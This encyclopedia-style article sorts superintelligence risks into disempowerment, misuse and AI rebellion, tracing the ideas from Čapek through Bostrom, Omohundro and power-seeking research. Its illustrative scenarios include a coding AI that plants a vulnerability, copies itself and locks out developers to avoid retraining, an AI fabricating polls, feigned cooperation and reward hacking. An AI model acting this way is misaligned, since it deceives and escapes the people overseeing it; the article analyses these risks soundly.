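# Loss of human value and dignity, abuse of AI, and AI rebellion: how the risks of superintelligence are told apart

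## The three harms and the terms used to sort them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Warnings about it cover at least three harms. People could lose their worth, their standing or their say in the world. Some people could use AI against others. AI systems could themselves act against people. The warnings often mix these harms together, although their causes and remedies differ.

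The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, lists the worries together in one sentence: economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security risks; and potentially human extinction. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

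Those two conditions address different worries. The demand for safety and control covers a system that escapes its makers and, read broadly, one that criminals or governments turn on other people. It would not stop a perfectly safe system from making people superfluous. Only the demand for public buy-in addresses that risk, and the public might well consent to such a system.

The signers are a strange mixture. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch press release (which now carries a later date), names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. By the end of the month, the Statement had about 65,000 signatures, including those of eight laureates,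 according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which also counts researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signers. The count later rose to 71,390 on one viewing of the Statement's own page and to 134,015 in the institute's list of open letters.

The institute released a US poll alongside the Statement. In Hardin's summary, 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current, unregulated course. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". If he calculated that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, he overstated the result, because respondents who didn't support the current course may have been undecided or may have wanted a regulated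 race.

The Center for AI Safety's earlier *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, has a much narrower subject. It asks the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and does not mention jobs, liberty or dignity.

Politicians took up the wider subject within a year. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The same week, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected the idea of any international scheme for governing it (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

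### One scene for each harm

Suppose AI systems in a country do what their owners and users ask, honestly and well. They treat patients, teach, keep the accounts and draft the laws. A hospital pharmacist there still has her title and an income, but nobody has asked her opinion on a prescription for years because the AI's is reliably better. She also sits on the town council, which approves plans that no member could improve or properly check. Nobody has wronged her and no system has malfunctioned, but she has nothing left to contribute or decide. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment when it happens across a society.

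A president who does not want to leave office could use an equally well-behaved system to stay in power. A coup ordinarily needs many people, and any of them may refuse. The system would read the opposition's messages, fly the drones and do the work of the officials who resigned, all because he told it to. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on help from other humans.

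An AI's obedience does not protect against misuse and may contribute to it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that highly capable aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people set for it, creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. It argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, but that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

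Shah and colleagues give an example from software work of a system that acts against its makers. Developers reward a coding system whenever the company deploys one of its proposed changes to a program. The system learns the goal of getting changes deployed, which is similar but not identical to writing good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less supervision, and it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

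Later in the story, the developers notice and try to retrain the system. It copies itself to other servers and locks the developers out, because retraining would end its deployments. Servers and survival help with almost any goal, so the system pursues them even though nobody designed it to want them. Researchers call this power-seeking. The whole scenario is popularly known as AI rebellion, but researchers mostly write about misalignment or loss of control.

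### Terms for capability and scale

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how many cognitive tasks an AI must do better than humans. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the definition in Hardin's press release requires only most such tasks. Unlike a chess program, a system that outperformed the best mathematicians, generals and negotiators at their own work would meet both definitions.

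Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, for instance a system that could take over nearly any office job. The threshold for this term also varies. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) require "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults across many kinds of non-physical work.

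These differences start to matter when someone writes a law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most other writers would call that AGI, or perhaps less. A system also qualifies, regardless of its general intelligence, if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A fairly narrow system might therefore qualify if it were dangerous enough.

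A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, widespread harm, such as millions of deaths or the breakdown of political order. An engineered pandemic would be an example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe even if most people were still alive.

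The severity of each of the three scenes therefore depends on how far it spreads and how long it lasts. The president's coup is a catastrophe for one country, and an existential one if his regime spreads everywhere and never ends. The pharmacist's story might be a private sadness, but if it happened to everyone and people permanently lost the ability to change course, it could be an existential catastrophe in which nobody dies.

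### Terms for causes

Misuse, or abuse, is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with AI, as when a hacker uses a system to attack a power grid. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. This excludes a president who deliberately causes harm with a system he commissioned himself, since the developer and user then want the same thing. The term "malicious use" in Bengio and colleagues includes his case, because it covers any use of AI to cause harm intentionally.

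An accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or user intending it. For example, a system that runs a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended, as with the coding system that pursues deployments.

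Misalignment and accidents can overlap. Nobody intended the harm the coding system did, so by the broad definition it is also an accident. Shah and colleagues separate the two by what the system knew. They call harm misalignment if the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake otherwise. They use "know" very loosely, to cover any reason for the harm already present in the system or its training. By this definition, a loan-scoring model with a learned bias against minority applicants is misaligned, even though it is not rebelling. An assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

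Structural risk is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single wrongdoer or faulty system. One example is firms replacing their staff because their rivals are doing so. Shah and colleagues' test is whether a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls could have prevented the harm. In the pharmacist's country it could not, because sacking any one manager or retraining any one system would have left her in the same position.

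Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The developers locked out by the coding system have lost control, at least of that system. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues require that there be no clear path to regaining control, whereas Aguirre, citing recent escapes from containment, says that companies "have already lost control of their products".

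Bengio and colleagues also separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. The pharmacist's council has lost control passively. So "loss of control", which most readers would associate with rebellion, can also describe a country where every AI system follows its instructions.

### What "value loss" and "dignity" can mean

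Someone who warns that AI will destroy human value may mean that people will lose their economic or social worth because nobody will need what they can do. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence of the economic loss from online freelance markets, where AI seems to have reduced demand for writing and translation and increased it for skills such as machine learning programming.

The same warning may mean that people's own values will erode. Shah and colleagues worry about everyone relying on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, which could lock existing values in place. That reliance could plausibly also weaken people's habit of working out their own moral views, even if nobody loses a job.

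Loss of human value may also mean that the future will lack what people care about. If an AI coding system ended up running the world, there might be an enormous amount of deployed software and no friendship or music.

An answer to one of these worries often doesn't answer the others. Generous payments to a translator who can no longer find work would replace her income but perhaps not her standing, and they would have no effect on anyone's moral judgement. A philosopher who argues that a future full of happy digital minds would be valuable is making a claim about what the future might contain, which doesn't address the translator's situation.

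"Dignity" is more confusing, because a sentence can be true in one sense of the word and false in the other. It can mean a worth that every person has and cannot lose, even under torture. It can also mean a standing and treatment that others can deny, as a welfare office does when software rejects a claim and no official will hear the appeal. When the Future of Life Institute lists "losses" of dignity, the word can only mean standing and treatment, since the other kind cannot be lost. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, asks in Hardin's press release for AI that "serves dignity and justice", a phrase that fits both senses.

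Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the welfare office, and one could say that AI cannot harm human dignity while the other says that it already has. The pharmacist is a harder case. Her worth is intact and everyone treats her politely, but people can still disagree about whether merely being unneeded is an indignity. That disagreement is about substance, so more careful definitions would not resolve it.

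### Sorting by cause and by outcome

Schemes for sorting AI risks mostly distinguish them by who acts, whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes suddenly or slowly, and what people lose.

| Scene | Who acts | Is the harm intended? | Pace | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved systems leave people with nothing to do | Many firms, offices and voters, none decisive | No | Slow | Worth, standing, a say |
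| A president seizes a country with an obedient system | A person | Yes, by the user | Sudden, perhaps after long preparation | Liberty, a say, perhaps lives |
| A coding system escapes correction | An AI system | By no human | Hidden at first, then sudden | Control, and whatever depends on it |

Real cases will be harder to sort. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that a person and a machine are both at fault. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. This would look like a rebellion, but a person would have ordered it.

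"Misuse" describes the cause of a harm (who acted, and with what intention), while "loss of dignity" describes its outcome (what people lost), so a single event can fall under both. For example, a government that uses AI to score its citizens, and then bars those with low scores from trains and schools, is both misusing AI and denying people their dignity.

Other causes, including misalignment, can produce much the same loss. In another example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned AI system that helps to plan a city chooses the layout it considers best, fabricates polls that support the layout and hides the complaints. The residents lose their say, as the pharmacist's council did, although the council's case involved no misaligned system.

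Shah and colleagues sort risks by cause to group those that call for similar countermeasures. Keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile users takes different tools from supervising an AI with bad goals. The Future of Life Institute's list consists almost entirely of outcomes. Extinction could result from a terrorist's virus or from a misaligned system, and signers do not have to specify the cause. That may be how Steve Bannon and Susan Rice came to sign the same text. The difference also makes the two lists hard to compare, since Shah and colleagues have no heading for dignity and the institute has none for misuse.

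## 1920–2014: from machine revolt to misaligned goals

### Revolt on stage and the early warnings

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh. An island factory sells them all over the world because they are cheap and ask for nothing. Eventually they revolt against their makers and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

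People mostly remember the revolt in Čapek's play, but the play also shows the other two harms. Governments buy robots as soldiers and fight wars with them. People with no work left stop having children. The robots rebel because they have come to resemble humans. One of the factory's scientists has secretly made some of them more like people, and a leader of the uprising says he wants to be a master over others.

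The fear itself was older. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, lists *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" among its precursors. Scientists began issuing their own warnings after the Second World War. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, predicted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that automation would cause worse unemployment than that of the 1930s. He also thought that a group of people might use machines, which are helpless by themselves, to control everyone else.

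Ten years later, in an article in *Science*, Wiener warned that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. This problem can arise without anyone abusing the machine or the machine rebelling. For example, a machine that learned to win war games might win a real war by the game's scoring but destroy the country it was fighting for. Elsewhere he compared such machines to the magic in "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

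The British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway progress in 1965. An "ultraintelligent" machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. In the passage that Burden quotes, Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is odd because a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control is already largely under control.

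### Decisions that computers should not make

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can, an objection that involves neither revolt nor superintelligence.

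Weizenbaum distinguished calculation from judgement. A computer might calculate which sentence best fits a convict's record, but he thought a judge also draws on having lived a human life, which no machine has done. He therefore wanted to keep computers out of any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, a question Weizenbaum considered obscene.

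Weizenbaum's objection is about dignity in the sense of a person's standing and treatment. If software wrongly rejects someone's welfare claim, most critics would complain about the mistake, and engineers can reduce mistakes. Weizenbaum's objection would also apply to a correct rejection if another person owed the claimant a hearing, so better AI doesn't weaken it.

The argument for a ban is less convincing when no person is available to do the job. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist whom Weizenbaum criticised, had proposed computer therapy partly because hospitals had too few therapists. If the alternative to a program is no treatment, it isn't obvious that a ban protects the patient's dignity. It is also hard to say which roles a ban should cover. Sentencing a murderer is presumably one of them, but issuing a parking fine might not be.

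### Catastrophes that people survive

The robot revolt in Čapek's play kills almost everyone, which is an obvious catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines existential risk broadly enough to also include futures in which many people, or their successors, are alive but have permanently lost most of their potential.

He sorted the possible disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a "crunch", humans live on but never develop into "posthumans", beings with far greater abilities. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that contains only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

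Bostrom lists superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In his example of a bang, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The result would be a shriek if a badly programmed machine instead took over and built a world around its faulty goals, or if the world came to reflect only the eccentric values of a small group that controlled the first superintelligence. Misalignment and misuse can end in the same class because Bostrom's classes describe outcomes.

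His main example of a whimper is slow competition that erodes our core values. Like the gradual disempowerment in the pharmacist's country, it requires neither a villain nor a faulty machine.

The wide definition has drawbacks. Nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable, as Bostrom acknowledges. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth eighty-year transition to a splendid posthuman world would be an existential disaster, because almost all of those people would die before it was complete. The crunch is also contentious, because a million years of contented, ordinary human life would qualify as a catastrophe even though many people would welcome it.

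Bostrom gave existential disaster a probability of at least 25%. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likely "bangs", or sudden extinctions, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. He also warned of a "good-story bias". Films show heroes defeating robot warriors because sudden extinction without a fight would be dull to watch, so people may overrate dramatic risks and underrate boring ones. If he was right, *R.U.R.* probably deserves less credence than it gets, and the pharmacist's story deserves more.

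A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that a superintelligence need not want what a human in its position would want. Humans rarely make willing slaves, but a machine could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to free itself. It could also have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. A world full of paperclips would satisfy the machine's goal but be worthless by human standards. The paper also raises the possibility of a false utopia, which looks attractive to us now but lacks something essential to human flourishing.

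### Leaving out one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for safe advanced AI in 2000, went further in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". In one example, an AI that shapes the future according to every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. In another, an AI that shares every human value except that someone be conscious to enjoy things could fill the galaxy with busy, sophisticated activity that nobody experiences.

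In both cases the designers got nearly everything right, yet the future is nearly worthless. This is value loss in the sense of a future that lacks what people care about. Yudkowsky thought that several values, though not all, are important enough that losing any one of them would ruin the rest.

He had already proposed a way to avoid writing the list by hand. As Burden describes it, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. The proposal does not specify how much agreement would be enough.

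The fragility argument is strongest against a system that optimizes an explicit, incomplete list of values as far as it can. The researcher Katja Grace objected in 2022 that image generators had learned to draw faces, noses included, without anyone listing the features. Learned values might likewise be slightly off rather than missing a vital part. This seems a good reply for ordinary situations. It is less reassuring about a system that searches for the best possible future, because the search could lead far from anything in its training, where small errors may become large.

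### Conflict without hatred

The argument that a machine with a worthless goal would not stay safely confined took shape in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He argued that harmless goals would not make a system harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The word does not imply that the systems have feelings.

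*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess and chooses whichever actions it expects to serve that goal best. It would play no more chess if someone switched it off, and less if someone changed its goal to playing checkers, so it has a reason to prevent both. More energy, matter and computing time would let it play more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them, so it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

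Almost any other goal could replace chess in this story. Bostrom generalised the point in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it instrumental convergence. Survival, a stable goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources would each help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent systems would probably pursue them. He combined this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant chess robot might still care only about chess.

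People can switch the machine off or retrain it, and they use land and energy that it could use. A system calculating the digits of pi could therefore have a reason to get rid of them. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the system "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. Bostrom saw in this the outline of an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, although, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, he hedged most of the steps.

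A machine's good behaviour would be poor evidence that it is safe. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines the pi machine cooperating for as long as this yields more digits, then turning on people as soon as it expects more digits from destroying humanity. Its goal stays the same throughout, whereas the robots in *R.U.R.* become dangerous because something in them has changed.

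Obvious fixes tend to fail in thought experiments of this kind. In one that Burden recounts, people ask an AI system for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

A shutdown button also causes problems. If the system gains too little from being shut down, it will resist anyone who tries to press the button, and if it gains too much, it will try to make people press it. Designers could make it indifferent, but then it may take wild risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. Nate Soares and colleagues described this trilemma, which, like the paperclip story, assumes a system that maximises a single quantity.

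### A worked example

A small calculation shows why survival might help with most goals. Suppose a system ends in state A if it lets its operators shut it down, but can choose between states B, C and D if it stays on. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1. The system knows the rewards and goes to the state with the highest one.

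Each state has the same chance of carrying the highest reward, and ties have probability zero. So:

P(shutdown is best) = 1/4

P(staying on is best) = 3/4

Counting gives the same result. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 4! = 24 ways, and the highest reward lands on A in 3! = 6 of them. In the other 18, the system does better by staying on, whether or not it fears dying. If there were 1,000 end states and shutdown still led to only one, staying on would be best with probability 999/1,000.

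In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results of this type for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. They used the same trick of swapping rewards between states. For every reward function that favours the option with fewer possibilities, they constructed a swapped version that favours the option with more.

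They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it, roughly, by the best reward an agent can get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. In the example, an agent in A can expect 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can still choose between B, C and D can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, so staying on counts as seeking power. This 3/4 is an amount of reward and equals the probability above only by coincidence.

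The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should avoid immediate death. This holds even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's normal scoring.

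The weak point is the assumption that goals are drawn at random, because developers don't choose them that way. Suppose they train the system so that obeying a shutdown request always brings a reward of 2, while no other state brings more than 1. The probability that staying on is best then drops from 3/4 to 0. If they instead train it only to finish tasks, and shutdown brings no reward because no task gets done, the probability rises to 1. Knowing how the system is trained can therefore move the probability to either extreme. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that rewards which don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

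The example also contains no people, and B, C and D could be harmless tasks such as watering plants, so a system that stays on to do them has not necessarily taken over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best strategies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Their theorems also cover only optimal behaviour, which real systems rarely achieve in complicated environments.

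### How much power, and compared with what?

Philosophers have since tested what the random-goals argument can establish. Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence named Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are then equally likely to favour either one, even if one of them is wiping out humanity.

Some biases appear when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row. Gallow finds that Sia will tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. The worked example shows the last of these preferences. In Gallow's version, Sia can take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. She will probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting.

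But an agent that tends to keep its choices open may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she will often pull the trigger, because that option leads to more choices. The bias also need not lead her to seek resources. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building an empire first would delay the delivery.

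Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who argue that AI takeover is a real risk, dismiss Gallow's objection in a footnote. They reply that most of the analysis concerns single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would involve sequences of them, and that the part on sequences doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. This reply seems too quick, because the roulette game is a sequence in which the bias towards more choices works against survival.

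Even goal preservation, apparently the safest item on Bostrom's list, is disputed. Gallow finds that Sia generally tends to protect her desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Sharadin's objection concerns the amount of power. Sharadin argues that an action helps with a goal only in comparison with some other action. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few systems will face only those two options. A habit of acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but it would help with fewer goals. For example, someone buying a stick of gum does as well with one dollar as with a million.

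In reply, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. A dollar is enough to buy the gum, but no amount of resources is enough to maximise pleasure everywhere. They expect companies to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. If they are right, Sharadin's claim about goals in general remains true but is little reassurance about the systems companies will build.

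The example of the paperclip-counting machine suggests that even a closed-ended goal may not be safe, because a system that maximises its probability of success can always use more resources to make success slightly more certain. People buying gum stop when the job is very probably done, and it is an open question whether advanced AI would do the same.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that taking over would take little effort for a vastly superior system, so even a modest benefit could justify it. A system could both seek power and use more direct methods, just as people drink water to stay alive and look after their health in other ways too.

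Gallow has a good answer to the claim that a takeover would have little downside for an AI system. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who makes this claim has already assumed something about the system's desires. If the system cares about people even moderately, harming them is a downside for it, however easily it could do so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every rival, since they may care somewhat about the welfare of foreigners.

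### Systems without a single goal

All of this assumes that an AI system has something like a goal and pursues it consistently. It might instead have competing habits that different situations trigger. In some forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the system learns which actions tend to be rewarded in which circumstances. The reward shapes these habits, but it need not become the system's goal. Such a system might acquire resources in one situation and ignore them in the next.

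Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this would make it safe. Planning is a flexible way to solve unfamiliar problems, so they expect any system that deserves the name AGI to be able to plan. A system trained on habits can learn to plan internally, and could then identify power as useful. Even without planning, training selects habits that work, and some of these may involve seizing control.

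The reply about planning is plausible, but a system that can plan may still have many goals that restrain one another, as most people's do. To support their point about habits, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random, which weakens this support. They also concede that systems with competing habits or closed-ended goals may be less drawn to extreme power. This matters for their wider argument about the trade-off between alignment and misuse, because such a system could be misaligned and still pose a lower risk of takeover.

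### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the clearest account of the gap in Bostrom's argument. The claim that many intelligent agents will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help with many goals. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that these agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

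Thorstad argues that a misaligned system would not necessarily lack such scruples, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but presumably harmless. The known cases of learned goals going wrong are mostly small and involve simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes.

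Thorstad also tried a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the language model GPT-4o. In it, a machine gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs, because it has been ordered to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad told the model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to cause tumours in anyone and gave sensible moral reasons.

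This is decent evidence that modern systems understand instructions better than the machines in the old thought experiments did, but weak evidence about what they would do with real power. A system can identify the right answer without being motivated to act on it, and Thorstad's own discussion of deception implies that a system with bad goals would have strong reason to give the same reply. Tests that put current models in tempting situations provide more direct evidence of how they would act than conversation does.

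The argument therefore supports the narrower claim that a system is likely to try to take control if it plans well, has an open-ended goal, gives little weight to people, and has a good chance of success. It doesn't establish that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion by formal means. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power, so instrumental convergence may not predict much. It predicts more for agents that could realistically gain absolute or nearly absolute power, and a superintelligence might well be one of them.

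Another argument for caution doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens who are on their way to Earth, could enslave or destroy us, and have intentions nobody can predict. Few people would find that situation acceptable, even if every argument that the aliens are hostile were flawed. The comparison applies only if developers don't know what goals their systems have. Gallow concludes that finding out will take empirical work on which desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.

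## 2015–2022: accident, misuse and structural risk

### Accidents

The arguments about power-seeking were hard to test because they concerned machines that did not yet exist. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, a group of machine-learning researchers, looked for safety problems they could study in existing systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), they wrote about accidents, a term familiar from other branches of engineering, because they thought talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative.

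"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case in which designers have a task in mind and the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as its example.

The designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase in its way, which is a "negative side effect". If it is rewarded for finding no mess, it may disable its own vision or hide from people who could point out more mess, which is "reward hacking".

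The objective may also be right but take too much effort to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Or the learning itself may go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop into a socket, and one that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office.

Some simple fixes would make the robot behave worse. A penalty for any change to the room would protect the vase, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. Penalising the robot's influence instead would create other problems. One common measure assigns only one bit of influence to control of a button that cuts off power to a million homes, because the robot can only press it or not. Such a penalty might even lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing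 it later.

Engineers in other fields could sometimes use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Amodei and colleagues mention its successful use on the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but they note that it is often not feasible for machine learning. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), conventional methods rely on control rules that programmers have written explicitly. A learned system's rules are instead contained in weights that people can't easily interpret.

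By this definition, even a superintelligence that turned everyone into paperclips would have caused an accident. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) therefore discusses the loss of control over a superhuman system under accidental risk. The word "accident" has the advantage of not implying that the machine is hostile. It also suits officials who would rather not discuss superintelligence. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) used it to warn policymakers about failures in cars, hospitals, power plants and weapons.

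### Malicious use

Amodei and colleagues mention deliberate abuse only in a short list of related problems, next to privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. Two years later, Dario Amodei and 25 co-authors published a long report on it, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They define malicious use loosely, as any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They judge harm from the victim's point of view, so a president's spying on his opponents counts as malicious use even if he calls it law enforcement.

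Brundage and colleagues divide the threats from malicious use of AI into digital, physical and political security. Attacks on digital security include hacking and fraud. A scam email tailored to one person works better than a generic one, but it takes skilled labour, so criminals have had to choose between a few convincing messages and millions of crude ones. AI makes that trade-off less severe. Attacks on political security include mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos. Brundage and colleagues worry most about these in authoritarian states, though they also expect damage to public debate in democracies.

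Physical security covers drones, vehicles and other machines. In one scenario, a cleaning robot enters a ministry unnoticed among robots of the same make. It sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. Unlike the robot with the wet mop, this one does exactly what its owner wants, so a better objective or more careful training would only make the attack more reliable.

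AI can also make people more willing to attack. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be present or look at the victim, and is harder to trace.

Brundage and colleagues exclude mass unemployment, races in which competitors neglect safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. They call these threats "real, important, and urgent" but outside their scope. The two best-known categories covered machine failures (accident) and attacks by people (misuse), so neither included the pharmacist whom nobody needs.

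### Two early grids

The earlier *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) put deliberate and accidental harm into one table, sorting dangerous systems by when and why they become dangerous. The cause can be external (someone's intent, someone's mistake or the environment) or internal (the system changes itself). Each cause can act before or after the system goes into use.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
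|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a killer robot, or a tester sabotages a program | A hacker reverses the goal of a system that cures cancer, so that it tries to cause cancer |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system misunderstands a command, or obeys a careless one |
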